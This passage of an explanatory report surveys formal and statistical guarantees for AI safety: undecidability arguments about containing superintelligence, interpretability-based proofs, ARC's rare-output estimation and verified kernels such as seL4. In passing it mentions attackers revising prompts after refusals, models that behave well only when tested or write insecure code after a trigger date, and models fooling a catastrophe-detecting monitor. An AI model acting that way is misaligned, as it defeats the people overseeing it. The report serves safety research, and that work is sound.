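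The order of the examples must carry no information, a condition that statisticians call exchangeability. If the developer collected her questions from hospital doctors and patients now ask them at home, the 90 per cent guarantee no longer holds. Even when it holds, the figure is only an average over all questions. If 1 question in 10 is about a rare disease, the program could be right on half of those and on 95 per cent of the others, and the guarantee would still be correct. A patient with a rare disease would want a figure for questions like hers, but *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an exact guarantee of that kind is generally impossible with a finite number of examples. Current research aims for guarantees between these two, such as a separate figure for each topic.

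Davidov and colleagues apply the same idea to safety by predicting how many responses a model will give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. They train a program to predict this number using some prompts, then use other prompts to correct its predictions so that the true number is at least as high as predicted for, say, 90 per cent of new prompts. If the prediction for a prompt is 500, a company could let users send that prompt a few hundred times. The company could also add stronger checks for prompts with low predictions. The researchers tested the method on a Llama model with a standard collection of prompts that tend to produce toxic text.

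The formal guarantee is weaker than 90 per cent, because the proof subtracts a margin for error:

√[(2γ² + 5)/*m* × ln(1/δ)]

Here *m* is the number of prompts used for the correction, and δ is the accepted chance that those prompts were an unlucky selection. The 
budget determines γ. If researchers can sample only one prompt in ten for long enough to check a prediction, γ is 10. With 10,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, the margin is then 25 percentage points, so the proof guarantees only 65 per cent. With γ = 1, the best case, it guarantees 85 per cent. Davidov and colleagues therefore choose in advance how long to sample each prompt, so as to limit γ.

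Unlike a simple count of failures, their method allows the responses to a prompt to depend on one another, so it could even cover an attacker who revises the prompt after every refusal. But the prompts, and the way the attacker revises them, must resemble those used for the correction. The guarantee also leaves out one prompt in ten by design, and an attacker who can work out which prompts those are will send only those.

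Other researchers have produced statistical certificates for bias, long conversations and how AI agents choose their tools. Wadhwa and colleagues, who list these certificates, say the certificates rely on sampling or smoothing, so they too depend on where the samples came from.

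## What the impossibility theorems show

BEAVER examines one prompt at a time, and the proofs about ACAS Xu cover a few dozen small networks. A single program that could take any AI system and report whether it is safe would be far more useful, but two theorems, from 1936 and 1953, imply that nobody can write one. The theorems don't rule out proving that a particular advanced AI system is safe, or controlling one, although some researchers conclude that they do.

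### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs stop, such as one that counts down from 10, and others run forever. A program that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes stops only if such a number exists, and mathematicians have been working on that question since 1742. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve this problem for every program and input.

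Suppose a program called Halts could always determine correctly whether a given program stops on a given input. Someone could then write a second program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program *P* and uses Halts to check whether *P* stops when its input is its own text. If Halts outputs yes, Contrary runs forever, and if Halts outputs no, Contrary stops at once. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore runs forever if Halts predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halts predicts that it will run forever. Halts is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

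Rice's theorem extends this to almost every question about what programs do. It applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program ever prints the word "boo". To find out whether *P* stops, someone could write a new program that runs *P* with its printing switched off and then prints "boo". The new program prints "boo" only if *P* stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. (Questions about a program's text are different. Anyone can look up whether the word "boo" appears in it.)

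Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, replace "boo" with harm. They assume a perfect definition of harm, so their result doesn't depend on the difficulty of defining it. Their program HaltHarm runs an arbitrary program in isolation and then harms people, so it is harmful only if the first program stops. Because no checker can determine whether every program stops, none can determine whether every program is harmful.

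To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They call the machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. They conclude that no algorithm can do this in every case. The Max Planck Society's press release about the paper is headlined *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which is a much stronger claim.

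The conclusion depends heavily on the requirement that the machine be allowed to act whenever its action is harmless. A guard program that runs other programs only if they come with a proof that they are harmless never lets a harmful program through, but it blocks some harmless ones. The theorem rules out only a verifier that is both sound (it blocks every harmful program) and complete (it allows every harmless one).

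Alfonseca and colleagues say that the best anyone can hope for is a small but positive error rate, but that is true only of a checker that isn't allowed to answer "don't know".

### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published a reply within weeks. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable, and researchers have proved that a whole operating system does what its specification requires.

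Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this, saying that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change can't be so restricted. CSER answers that such a machine wouldn't have to run arbitrary programs, because the problems people care about aren't arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program by hand, but people choose which calculations to do, for reasons others can often understand.

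CSER is right that the theorem doesn't apply to a machine built this way. But many current AI agents write programs and run them, so they fit the 2021 paper's assumption better than a train scheduler does. CSER also acknowledges that a program can be predictable in principle and still have consequences that nobody foresees.

Yampolskiy also thinks that makers of AI must show it is safe. His reply in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concedes that safety researchers are "theoretically" correct that they could design a particular system with the properties they want. But he doubts that they will build the first general AI. A big machine learning conference attracts over 10,000 people, and its safety workshop perhaps 100. Even if safety researchers are ten times as productive as the rest, he estimates, they have at most a 9 per cent chance of building it. He therefore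 puts the chance of "having to deal with an arbitrary AI" at about 91 per cent.

This is a forecast about people, not a theorem, and attendance at a workshop is weak evidence for it. The argument also uses "arbitrary" in two senses. A system whose makers don't care about safety is still one particular system, and the theorem doesn't rule out proving things about it. His better point is that people who don't care about proofs will probably build systems that are very hard to prove anything about.

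Yampolskiy also offers his own proof that complete control is impossible. He imagines giving an obedient AI system the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order said. Either way, he says, it is out of control. But this shows only that some orders contradict themselves. A soldier can't follow that order either, and that doesn't make armies uncontrollable. A system that replied "that order makes no sense" and waited for another would still be fully under control.

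For other kinds of control, he argues that people lose either safety or control as a system relies more on its own judgement. If someone in a self-driving car says "stop", a system that obeys literally stops in the middle of the motorway. One that understands intentions looks for a rest stop, and one that decides for itself what is good for people might drive to the gym. This is a reasonable worry about handing decisions to machines, but it has nothing to do with computability. He grants that a compromise between control and autonomy could be very useful with only limited risk, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that there is "no such thing as partial safety" where extinction is possible.

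Researchers still draw similar conclusions from undecidability. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, write that perfect alignment of AI agents with human values is "mathematically unattainable" and propose letting agents with different goals keep one another in check. But undecidability limits what a general checker can establish, so a system could be perfectly aligned without any checker being able to confirm it.

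### Real computers are finite

Turing's proof is about an idealised computer with unlimited memory. A real computer with *M* bits of memory has 2^*M* possible states. If it receives no new input and runs for more than 2^*M* steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. So a checker could in principle watch it for that long to find out whether it ever stops.

In practice this doesn't help much. A million bits, about an eighth of a megabyte, allow 2^1,000,000 states, a number with about 300,000 digits. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) adds that the checker would need a much larger computer than the one it checks, and that checking that computer would take an even larger one. This is a good argument against checking every state, but a proof can be much shorter than a list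 of states.

The halting problem doesn't arise for a language model that answers a single prompt. The network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, and the software cuts the response off at a maximum length. With an exact definition of a harmful response, it would be decidable whether any prompt could produce one, because the number of possible prompts is finite. Checking every prompt would be hopelessly slow, and the NP-completeness of verifying networks suggests that no method is fast in every case. The size of the network and the lack of an exact definition of harm, rather than Turing's theorem, are why nobody has proved a chatbot harmless.

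Agents are different because they run in loops. The software carries out what the model has written, gives it the result and runs it again, and nothing guarantees that the loop ends. Melo and colleagues would make it end by adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They suggest limits of around 2^80 on the number of cases a checker has to go through. That is still generous, since a million computers each checking a billion cases a second would need 38 years.

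Another proposal is to give the agent a reward that shrinks the longer it runs, until the loss from continuing exceeds the value of any task. That guarantees a stop only if the agent pursues this reward and can gain by stopping. Training may produce an agent that pursues something else, whereas a counter in the surrounding software doesn't depend on what the agent pursues.

### Building only what can be proved

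Melo and colleagues argue that developers should stop trying to align arbitrary models after training and instead build models from parts with known properties. They start with a few components that provably have some property and a few ways of combining them that preserve it, so everything built from these has the property. For example, one layer of a network always finishes its calculation, and so does any finite stack of layers. Developers can build an unlimited number of systems this way, but nobody can prove anything about countless others.

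Their proposal for alignment is a filter. A program called the judge checks whether the model's output is acceptable for the given input. If it isn't, the filter replaces it with a harmless standard answer. As long as the model and the judge always stop, the combined system provably never gives an answer that the judge rejects, no matter what the model does, so the guarantee doesn't require anyone to understand the model.

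This is a real guarantee, but it assumes that somebody has already turned human values into a program that can serve as the judge. Melo and colleagues admit that writing this program would be the main difficulty in practice. A judge that looks at one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up over many steps. For example, an agent that orders the ingredients of a bomb one by one, from different shops, may never produce an output that is unacceptable on its own.

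The word "resolve" in their title is therefore too strong. As they say themselves, the alignment of a system that always stops is decidable, but the system may still be misaligned. A program can do plenty of damage even if it stops after one second.

The theorems still rule out a universal checker. No person or future AI system can write a program that correctly classifies every model a company might submit to a regulator as "safe" or "unsafe". Auditors may also be unable to find some hidden behaviour in a finished model. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions about hard mathematical problems, no efficient inspection can detect certain kinds.

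### Accurate, trusted and human-level

A newer theorem concerns AI systems that do the checking. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level all at once. They give these words strict meanings:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate, whether because of a proof or because of experience.
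- A system is human-level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Suppose an AI system *A* has to determine whether a program stops on every input. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program *G* that takes as input a program *P* and a record of a calculation. *G* checks whether the record shows, step by step, how *A* examined *P* and concluded that *P* always stops. If it doesn't, *G* stops immediately. If it does, *G* runs *P* on the same input that *G* received, then outputs something different from *P*'s output.

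If *A* is accurate, *G* always stops, because it runs *P* only when *A* has correctly concluded that *P* always stops. But *A* can never conclude that *G* always stops. If it did, somebody could give *G* its own text and the record of *A*'s reasoning, and *G* would have to output something different from its own output. So *A* has to answer "don't know". Anyone who trusts *A*, however, can take its accuracy as given and conclude from the first sentence that *G* always stops, which *A* can't do.

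The result depends heavily on the definition of trust. Without trusting *A*, people can prove only that *G* stops *if A is accurate*, and an AI system could prove that too. Trusting *A* lets people drop the condition and conclude that *G* stops, but if they are wrong to trust *A*, that conclusion may be wrong. Someone who only thinks that *A* is right 99.9 per cent of the time has good reason to believe that *G* stops, but cannot prove it.

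The definition of "human-level" is also very demanding, since a single failure disqualifies a system. An AI system could solve every problem mathematicians have ever posed and still not count as human-level because it fails on one program written to refer to it. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their result is about the worst case and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also distinguish their result from an older argument by John Lucas and Roger Penrose that human minds can do what no machine can. Critics of that argument reply that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound either.

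Training a new version of *A* to handle *G* doesn't solve the problem, because somebody can construct another *G* for the new version. Weakening the definitions doesn't always help either. Panigrahy and Sharan let the probability that a system answers "halts" differ from the program's true probability of halting by up to 0.25. For any such system that always finishes, there is still a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99 per cent, but on which the system must always abstain.

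The problem remains even though real computers are finite. For any number of steps *T*, there is a program that won't stop within *T* steps. People who trust *A* can easily prove this, but *A* itself needs almost *T* steps to reach that answer. Another version of the theorem is about whether a program ever enters a state that somebody has defined as harmful, rather than whether it stops. This version applies to any checker that always finishes and doesn't enter such states itself.

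This is a modest limitation for someone who wants to use AI to verify AI. A trustworthy checker will fail to certify some harmless programs, including some that refer to the checker itself. As with the guard that requires a proof, some harmless programs therefore won't be allowed to run.

### Whom the theorems help

Mathematics rules out a tool that could judge every possible AI system, which is a good answer to anyone who demands one. But people mostly want to know about the systems that companies actually build, and the companies choose what to build. A model would be no less likely to cause a disaster if a proof were impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people use their phones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that this confidence, which comes from long experience with phones, carries over to superintelligence.

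The theorems are more useful to those who demand proof, at least if they want developers to provide it. No program can find a proof of safety for every safe program, but checking someone else's proof is routine. This favours requiring companies to design systems that can be proved safe and to submit the proofs, rather than having a regulator examine whatever systems they submit. The theorems don't help anyone show that AI is dangerous. Yampolskiy is in effect asking for a ban, because he demands that developers prove safety while arguing that they can't. He has to justify a ban by the size of the risk, which can't be derived from a theorem about computation.

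The theorems also show an asymmetry between proving danger and proving safety. Running a simulation for long enough will reveal any harm a program would eventually do in it, but may never establish that a harmless program is harmless. On Turing's idealised computer, there are harmless programs that a given set of axioms can't prove harmless. So a sceptic who demands a demonstration of danger is asking for something that exists whenever the danger is real, while a demand for a proof of safety may be impossible to meet even for a safe system. But the demonstration could take longer than anyone can wait, and nobody has a simulation of the world good enough to run it in.

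## Proofs that use an understanding of how a model works

The simplest way to prove something about a network is to run it on every input. Suppose a network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. There are 64^4, or about 17 million, possible lists, and a computer can run the network on all of them. But each extra number multiplies the number of lists by 64, so with ten numbers there are about 10^18. Bound propagation covers whole ranges of inputs at once, but its bounds get looser or take longer to compute as networks grow.

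People who know how a program works can often prove things about it without checking every case. If a program goes through a list and keeps the largest number so far, a few lines of reasoning show that it gives the right answer for lists of any length. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's weights to find out, in terms people can understand, which algorithm the network carries out. If they could do this for a large network, they might be able to prove things about it with a short argument.

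### Proving that a network finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made the first full attempt at such proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers. Each had a single layer made up only of attention, the step that sets how much each input token counts towards the output. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92 per cent of all lists.

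The weights show how the network finds the largest of four numbers. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. In the list 5, 12, 30, 31, for example, 31 gets about 77 per cent of the attention and 30 gets nearly all the rest. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their attention, so it usually outputs the largest. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small, which is true of about 1 list in 7,000.

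Each of the researchers' proofs consists of a program that calculates a figure from a network's weights, and a mathematical argument that, for every network of this design, the figure never exceeds the network's true accuracy. A mistaken explanation of how the network works can therefore make the guaranteed accuracy uselessly low, but not false.

The researchers tried 102 proof strategies. The table gives four of them, with averages over the 151 networks.

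| What the program goes through | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Pairs, with cruder estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

Three numbers are enough because, in a network with one attention layer, the output for a mixed list is a blend of the outputs for simpler ones. For example, the network is right about a list that contains 5, 9 and 40 and ends in 31 if it is right about every list of 5s, 40s and a final 31, and about every list of 9s, 40s and a final 31. To save more work, the program assumes the worst possible order of the numbers, which lowers the accuracy it can prove. The proof allows for up to about 790,000 wrong answers, although the networks actually give about 13,000.

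The proofs that use only pairs rely on more of the explanation, such as the claim that the attention a number gets hardly depends on which number comes last. This claim is only roughly true, so the program has to allow for the worst case wherever the network departs from it. Among proofs of this kind, the proved accuracy tended to be higher for networks that fitted the explanation better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, wherever they come from, and lists two later papers, from 2024 and 2025, that use the method.

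As a safety guarantee, 95.3 per cent would be very poor, since it allows a failure on 1 input in 21. The result is also an average, so it doesn't show which inputs fail. But the proof with three numbers takes about four million times less computation than trying every list, and it keeps most of the guarantee.

### Small errors that add up

Any explanation of a network leaves something out. After the researchers had described the main pattern in the weights, small irregular numbers with no apparent purpose remained. Suppose there are 100 of these, and each shifts the output up or down by 0.01. If the directions are random, the total shift is usually around 0.1. If the directions are all the same, the total is 1, and a proof has to allow for that unless someone can show that it doesn't happen.

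Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with a single layer. The network's attention comes from multiplying several tables of weights together. When they simplified each table separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy they could prove fell to almost nothing. They could avoid this by multiplying out the full tables, but the simplification was meant to avoid that computation.

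Errors have many more chances to build up in a network with many layers. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why they don't. If so, an explanation that satisfies a person may still be useless for a proof, and better interpretability research won't necessarily fix that.

### Turning a network into code

One way to deal with the leftovers is to discard the whole network and keep only its algorithm. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small example. He and Ziming Liu trained a recurrent network to add binary numbers. Such a network reads its input step by step and carries a memory from each step to the next. An automated procedure then wrote out the network's algorithm in Python. They transferred the code to Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it adds any two numbers correctly.

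Schoolchildren learn the same algorithm. At each position, it adds the two digits and the carry, writes down the last digit of the result and carries the rest. To prove it correct, one can show that after *n* positions

(number written so far) + carry × 2^*n* = sum of the last *n* digits of both inputs, read as numbers

This is true at the start, when everything is 0, and each step keeps it true. So it holds for numbers of any length, including numbers far longer than any in the training data.

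The proof applies only to the code, however. A network might store the carry as 0.98 or 0.03 instead of 1 or 0, and over 10,000 digits these small errors might grow enough to turn a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1. To extend the guarantee to the network, somebody would have to prove that it always gives the same answer as the code, and that proof would have to deal with the leftovers again. Testing the code and the network on random sums would give only a statistical bound on how often they disagree.

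If the code replaces the network, nobody needs that link. It doesn't matter whether the procedure interpreted the network correctly, because code that added incorrectly would have failed the proof. But this works only because addition has an exact definition. Most of what people ask of language models, such as the kind letter to an aunt, can't be defined that precisely.

Tegmark expects large models to be more manageable than they look. He thinks the vast majority of their parameters store facts, which engineers could move into a database, and only the small remainder contains algorithms that need proofs. That would help if he is right, but facts can be dangerous too. A provably correct lookup program will return the recipe for a nerve agent if the database contains it.

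### Assuming independence until there is a reason not to

Another way to deal with the leftovers is to stop assuming the worst about them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. It looks for "heuristic arguments", calculations that treat quantities as independent until someone finds a reason they aren't and revises the calculation.

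The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a program flags an AI model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold for one input in 10^18. Estimating the three rates separately takes about 3 million samples, while finding one catastrophic output by sampling would take about 10^18.

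Suppose somebody looks inside the model and finds that the second and third conditions always occur together. The estimate rises to 1 in 10^12. If all three always occur together, it rises to 1 in 10^6. That is a trillion times the original figure, even though the original calculation contained no mistake.

The same approach works on the small network *y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). If *x* follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each neuron outputs 0.40 on average, so *y* averages 0.80. One can calculate this without running the network. Each neuron's variance (the average squared distance from its mean) is 0.34, so the variance of *y* would be 0.68 if the neurons were independent. But they are never active at the same time, and accounting for this lowers the estimate to the correct value, 0.36.

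ARC calls such estimates mechanistic. It has no exact definition of the word, but the main rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a rough calculation suggests that a model's average output is 0, and the model then outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Sampling would put the average close to 1. A mechanistic estimate applies those results only to the 100 inputs tested, so it stays near 0 until somebody finds out why the model outputs 1. This makes sense for a model that may behave well only when it is being tested, though it would be perverse for most programs.

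ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanations. An explanation might be as large as the network and just as unreadable. A program would use it to calculate the estimate. This is a much weaker kind of understanding than Gross and colleagues wanted, though it may be easier to get for a large model.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Most tests will miss a failure that happens once in a billion requests. Such a failure still matters because people send language models billions of queries a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. A change in the kind of inputs can also make a rare failure common, as with a model that writes insecure code only after a certain date.

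Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate such probabilities for small transformers. They compared two approaches:

- **Importance sampling** searches for inputs that produce the rare output and corrects for the search. If the search makes an input 1,000 times as likely to come up as it normally would be, a hit on that input counts as only a thousandth of a hit.
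- **Activation extrapolation** fits a probability distribution to the scores the model gives to possible outputs, and uses its shape to estimate how often a rare output would win.

Importance sampling and extrapolation both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. This was disappointing for ARC because importance sampling, unlike extrapolation, still has to find an input that triggers the output.

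*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) finds problems with both importance sampling and extrapolation. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no input that triggers them, so its estimate is zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate because it transforms the model's internal values to be uncorrelated and then treats them as independent. Uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. For example, if *x* is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then *x* and *x*² are uncorrelated, but *x* determines *x*². The paper also describes breaking a rare event into more likely steps. If 1 in 10 inputs reach a certain score, 1 in 10 of those reach a higher one, and so on, six steps are enough to estimate a probability of one in a million.

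ARC's strongest result so far is about untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of ReLU networks with random weights when the inputs follow a bell curve. An algorithm starts with the means and variances of the inputs and uses them to calculate the means and variances for each layer in turn. More detailed versions also track how groups of three or four neurons vary together. The method resembles bound propagation, but it passes on typical values instead of limits.

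For networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four, using the same amount of computation. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The researchers also prove that, for a somewhat different type of neuron and a fixed number of layers, the advantage grows in proportion to the width.

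The method does especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a neuron's total exceeds 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. With that much computation, sampling is worse than always guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. The method's typical error was under 30 per cent even for probabilities 100 times lower, or about 1 in 570,000. It beat the other methods they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

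The four-layer networks have about 330,000 weights, but the weights are random and don't do anything useful. Training gives a network structure, and the method has no good guarantees for structured networks. According to *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), merely matching sampling on a trained network with 432 parameters would be "a major research breakthrough". ARC has since set up a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve its estimates for random networks with eight hidden layers. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says ARC hopes to solve random networks first and then adapt the method to each step of training.

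### Whether an estimate could be enough

A heuristic estimate is weaker than a proof because new information can overturn it. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the three earlier conditions always occur together for a reason nobody has found, the formula of Ord and colleagues gives a probability of catastrophe of about 1 in 100 million. That is ten billion times the estimate of 1 in 10^18. So the estimate is useful only to someone with good grounds to think that no important reason is missing.

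The Alignment Research Center (ARC) answers that such reasons exist and that people can find them. Mike Winer, who works at ARC, sets out the argument in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. He accepts that an estimate based on assuming independence "could have terrible performance". But he argues that if a result would be a wild coincidence under that assumption, there is always some structure that explains it, and the estimate can take that structure into account. He calls this the no-coincidence principle. It is a conjecture, and *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes a class of random networks on which to study a formal version.

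Even if a reason always exists, it may be impossible to find in a finished network. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. ARC therefore wants to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it appears. It says that even if this took as much computation as the training, the burden would be small compared with a catastrophe. That is reasonable, but nobody has shown that the method would need so little computation.

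The other argument for estimates is that they could change how developers train models. Ordinary training can correct only failures that turn up in the samples. If developers could estimate the probability of a failure from the weights, they could train the model to reduce that probability even if the failure had never occurred. In a simple test of this idea, Wu and colleagues trained a network 8 neurons wide, without using samples, to imitate a random network 16 neurons wide. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

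For a real model, ARC would also need a program that reliably recognises catastrophic outputs, though a more capable model might fool it. ARC would need a description of the prompts that people send, too. Winer would learn about the prompts from samples, arguing that training may have shaped the model to fool its developers, but nobody has shaped the world that way. That holds for requests for help with homework, but not for prompts from attackers, who choose them to make the model fail.

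Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, puts its chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent. In *Returning to ARC*, he says it is very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but less than 50 per cent likely that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He says nobody can currently predict from the workings of GPT-5.6 what share of a set of simple maths problems it will solve. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

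## Proofs about the software around a model

A language model runs inside ordinary software. Programs pass the user's text to the model, keep customers' conversations separate and, if the model works as an agent, carry out the actions it selects. These programs are much easier to prove things about than the model, because a programmer designs each part to do a particular job and can often prove that it does so without looking at the rest. The requirements, such as "no program can read another program's memory without permission", are also easier to write down. If a proof fails, the programmer can change the faulty line and try again, whereas retraining a model may change all of its behaviour.

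### An operating-system kernel with a proof

The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine every other program on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's C code always follows its specification. The proof covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4.

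The team described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification defines what each request to the kernel does, a more detailed one adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code implements them. The team proved that the detailed specification allows everything the C code can do, and that the abstract specification allows everything the detailed one allows. So if someone proves that the abstract specification rules out a certain kind of failure, the C code can't fail in that way.

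Most of the effort went into invariants, which are statements that hold at the start and that every operation keeps true. For example, the kernel stores some lists in which each item points to the next one, and one invariant is that the next item always points back. The team had to show that nothing in the kernel breaks this. They proved more than 150 invariants, many of which depend on one another.

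Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including 9 for tools and libraries. It is 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of C. Updating the proof also took a lot of work. One new feature changed less than 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke invariants that other parts relied on.

But the proof exposed mistakes that ordinary use had missed. Before the team began proving things about the C code in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had turned up 16 defects, and the proof turned up another 144. Most were simple, such as typing errors, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. There is similar evidence from CompCert, a compiler that translates C into machine instructions and has a correctness proof. The seL4 project quotes researchers who spent about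 six years of processor time testing it. As of early 2011, it was the only compiler they had tested in which they couldn't find errors that produce wrong instructions.

The proof of seL4 still depends on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists. The main ones are:

- The hardware works as specified.
- About 340 lines of low-level code, and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel, are correct.
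- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor don't overwrite the kernel.

The rowhammer attack on computer memory violates the first of these assumptions. The proof that secrets don't leak also assumes that the mathematical model of the hardware includes every route information can travel. The developers know it doesn't, because a program can sometimes work out a secret from how long an operation takes. In 2009 they also had to assume that the translation from C into machine instructions was correct, but seL4 reports a later proof that covers the instructions themselves. Anyone deciding whether to trust the kernel can examine this short list of assumptions instead of reading thousands of lines of code.

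### Attackers against proofs

The HACMS programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether proofs stop real attackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that professional hackers first had six weeks to attack the programme's vehicles, and found serious weaknesses in all of them. For example, they could take over a small quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer.

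Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software. They proved that attacks which exploit errors in how a program handles memory can't work, and that the quadcopter ignores any message without valid credentials. They also proved that the motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that arrives. The hackers got another six weeks and access to all the source code and design documents, but failed to break in.

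The rules excluded attacks on the hardware and attacks that needed physical access to the quadcopter. Six weeks without a break-in is consistent with the proofs, but it is only test evidence. The proofs also do not restrict what an authorised operator may do, so a valid message could still order the quadcopter to fly into a crowd. Similarly, the kernel of a proved operating system can stop an AI agent from opening files it has no permission to open, but it cannot check whether the agent misuses the files it is allowed to open.

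### Why an untrusted author is good enough

People write proofs like these in a proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle (the seL4 team used Isabelle). A proof assistant is built around a small checker that contains the rules of logic. Developers also call this checker a kernel, but it is unrelated to an operating system kernel. The checker accepts a statement only if it is an axiom or definition, or follows by one of the rules from statements already accepted.

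Take the bank's transfer program again, which refuses any transfer larger than the sender's balance. A proof that the sender's balance never falls below zero has three steps:

1. The program subtracts the amount *a* from the balance *b* only if *a* ≤ *b*.
2. If *a* ≤ *b*, then *b* − *a* ≥ 0.
3. So the new balance, *b* − *a*, is at least 0.

The checker confirms that step 1 matches the program, that step 2 is valid arithmetic, and that step 3 follows from both. If the author leaves out step 1, the checker rejects step 3. It applies the same tests whether the author is a mathematician or an AI system that is guessing or even trying to deceive, so a bad proof wastes time but is not accepted.

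The checker could contain a mistake, or its axioms could contradict each other. The developers of seL4 think false assumptions about the hardware are much more likely to cause problems. Someone still has to check that the proof's author hasn't added axioms, because the right axiom makes any statement provable.

### What models could prove in 2026

Proofs like the one for seL4 are rare because they take so much work. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, largely gave up on formal verification around 2015 and turned to random testing, which finds bugs in programs with millions of lines. He now thinks verification may become practical, because the models of late 2025 were so much better at writing proofs. With their help he proved a sizeable result in Lean, which he had never used before. ARIA, the British research agency, funds his current work on such proofs, so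 he has a stake in verification becoming practical, but others have also measured the models' ability to write proofs.

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao 2026), a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised at MIT, tests whether a model can write both a program and a Lean proof that the program meets a given specification. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 95 per cent of 423 such tasks when allowed up to 50 attempts and searches per task. Yao concludes that researchers need harder tasks, drawn from modern code.

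*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) built a harder set from the proofs for a cryptography library that the messaging service Signal uses. Early results on it were weak. A proof about one part of such a library relies on definitions and results from many others, and the model has to find the right ones. Models can prove small programs correct, but the theses don't show that they could prove something like seL4 correct on their own.

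Donaldson also expects AI to help maintain proofs, since models are good at repairing a proof after someone changes the program. That would reduce work that the seL4 team found hard to avoid. He is less hopeful about methods that search through every state of a program, because a capable model doesn't reduce the number of states.

### Mistakes in the specification

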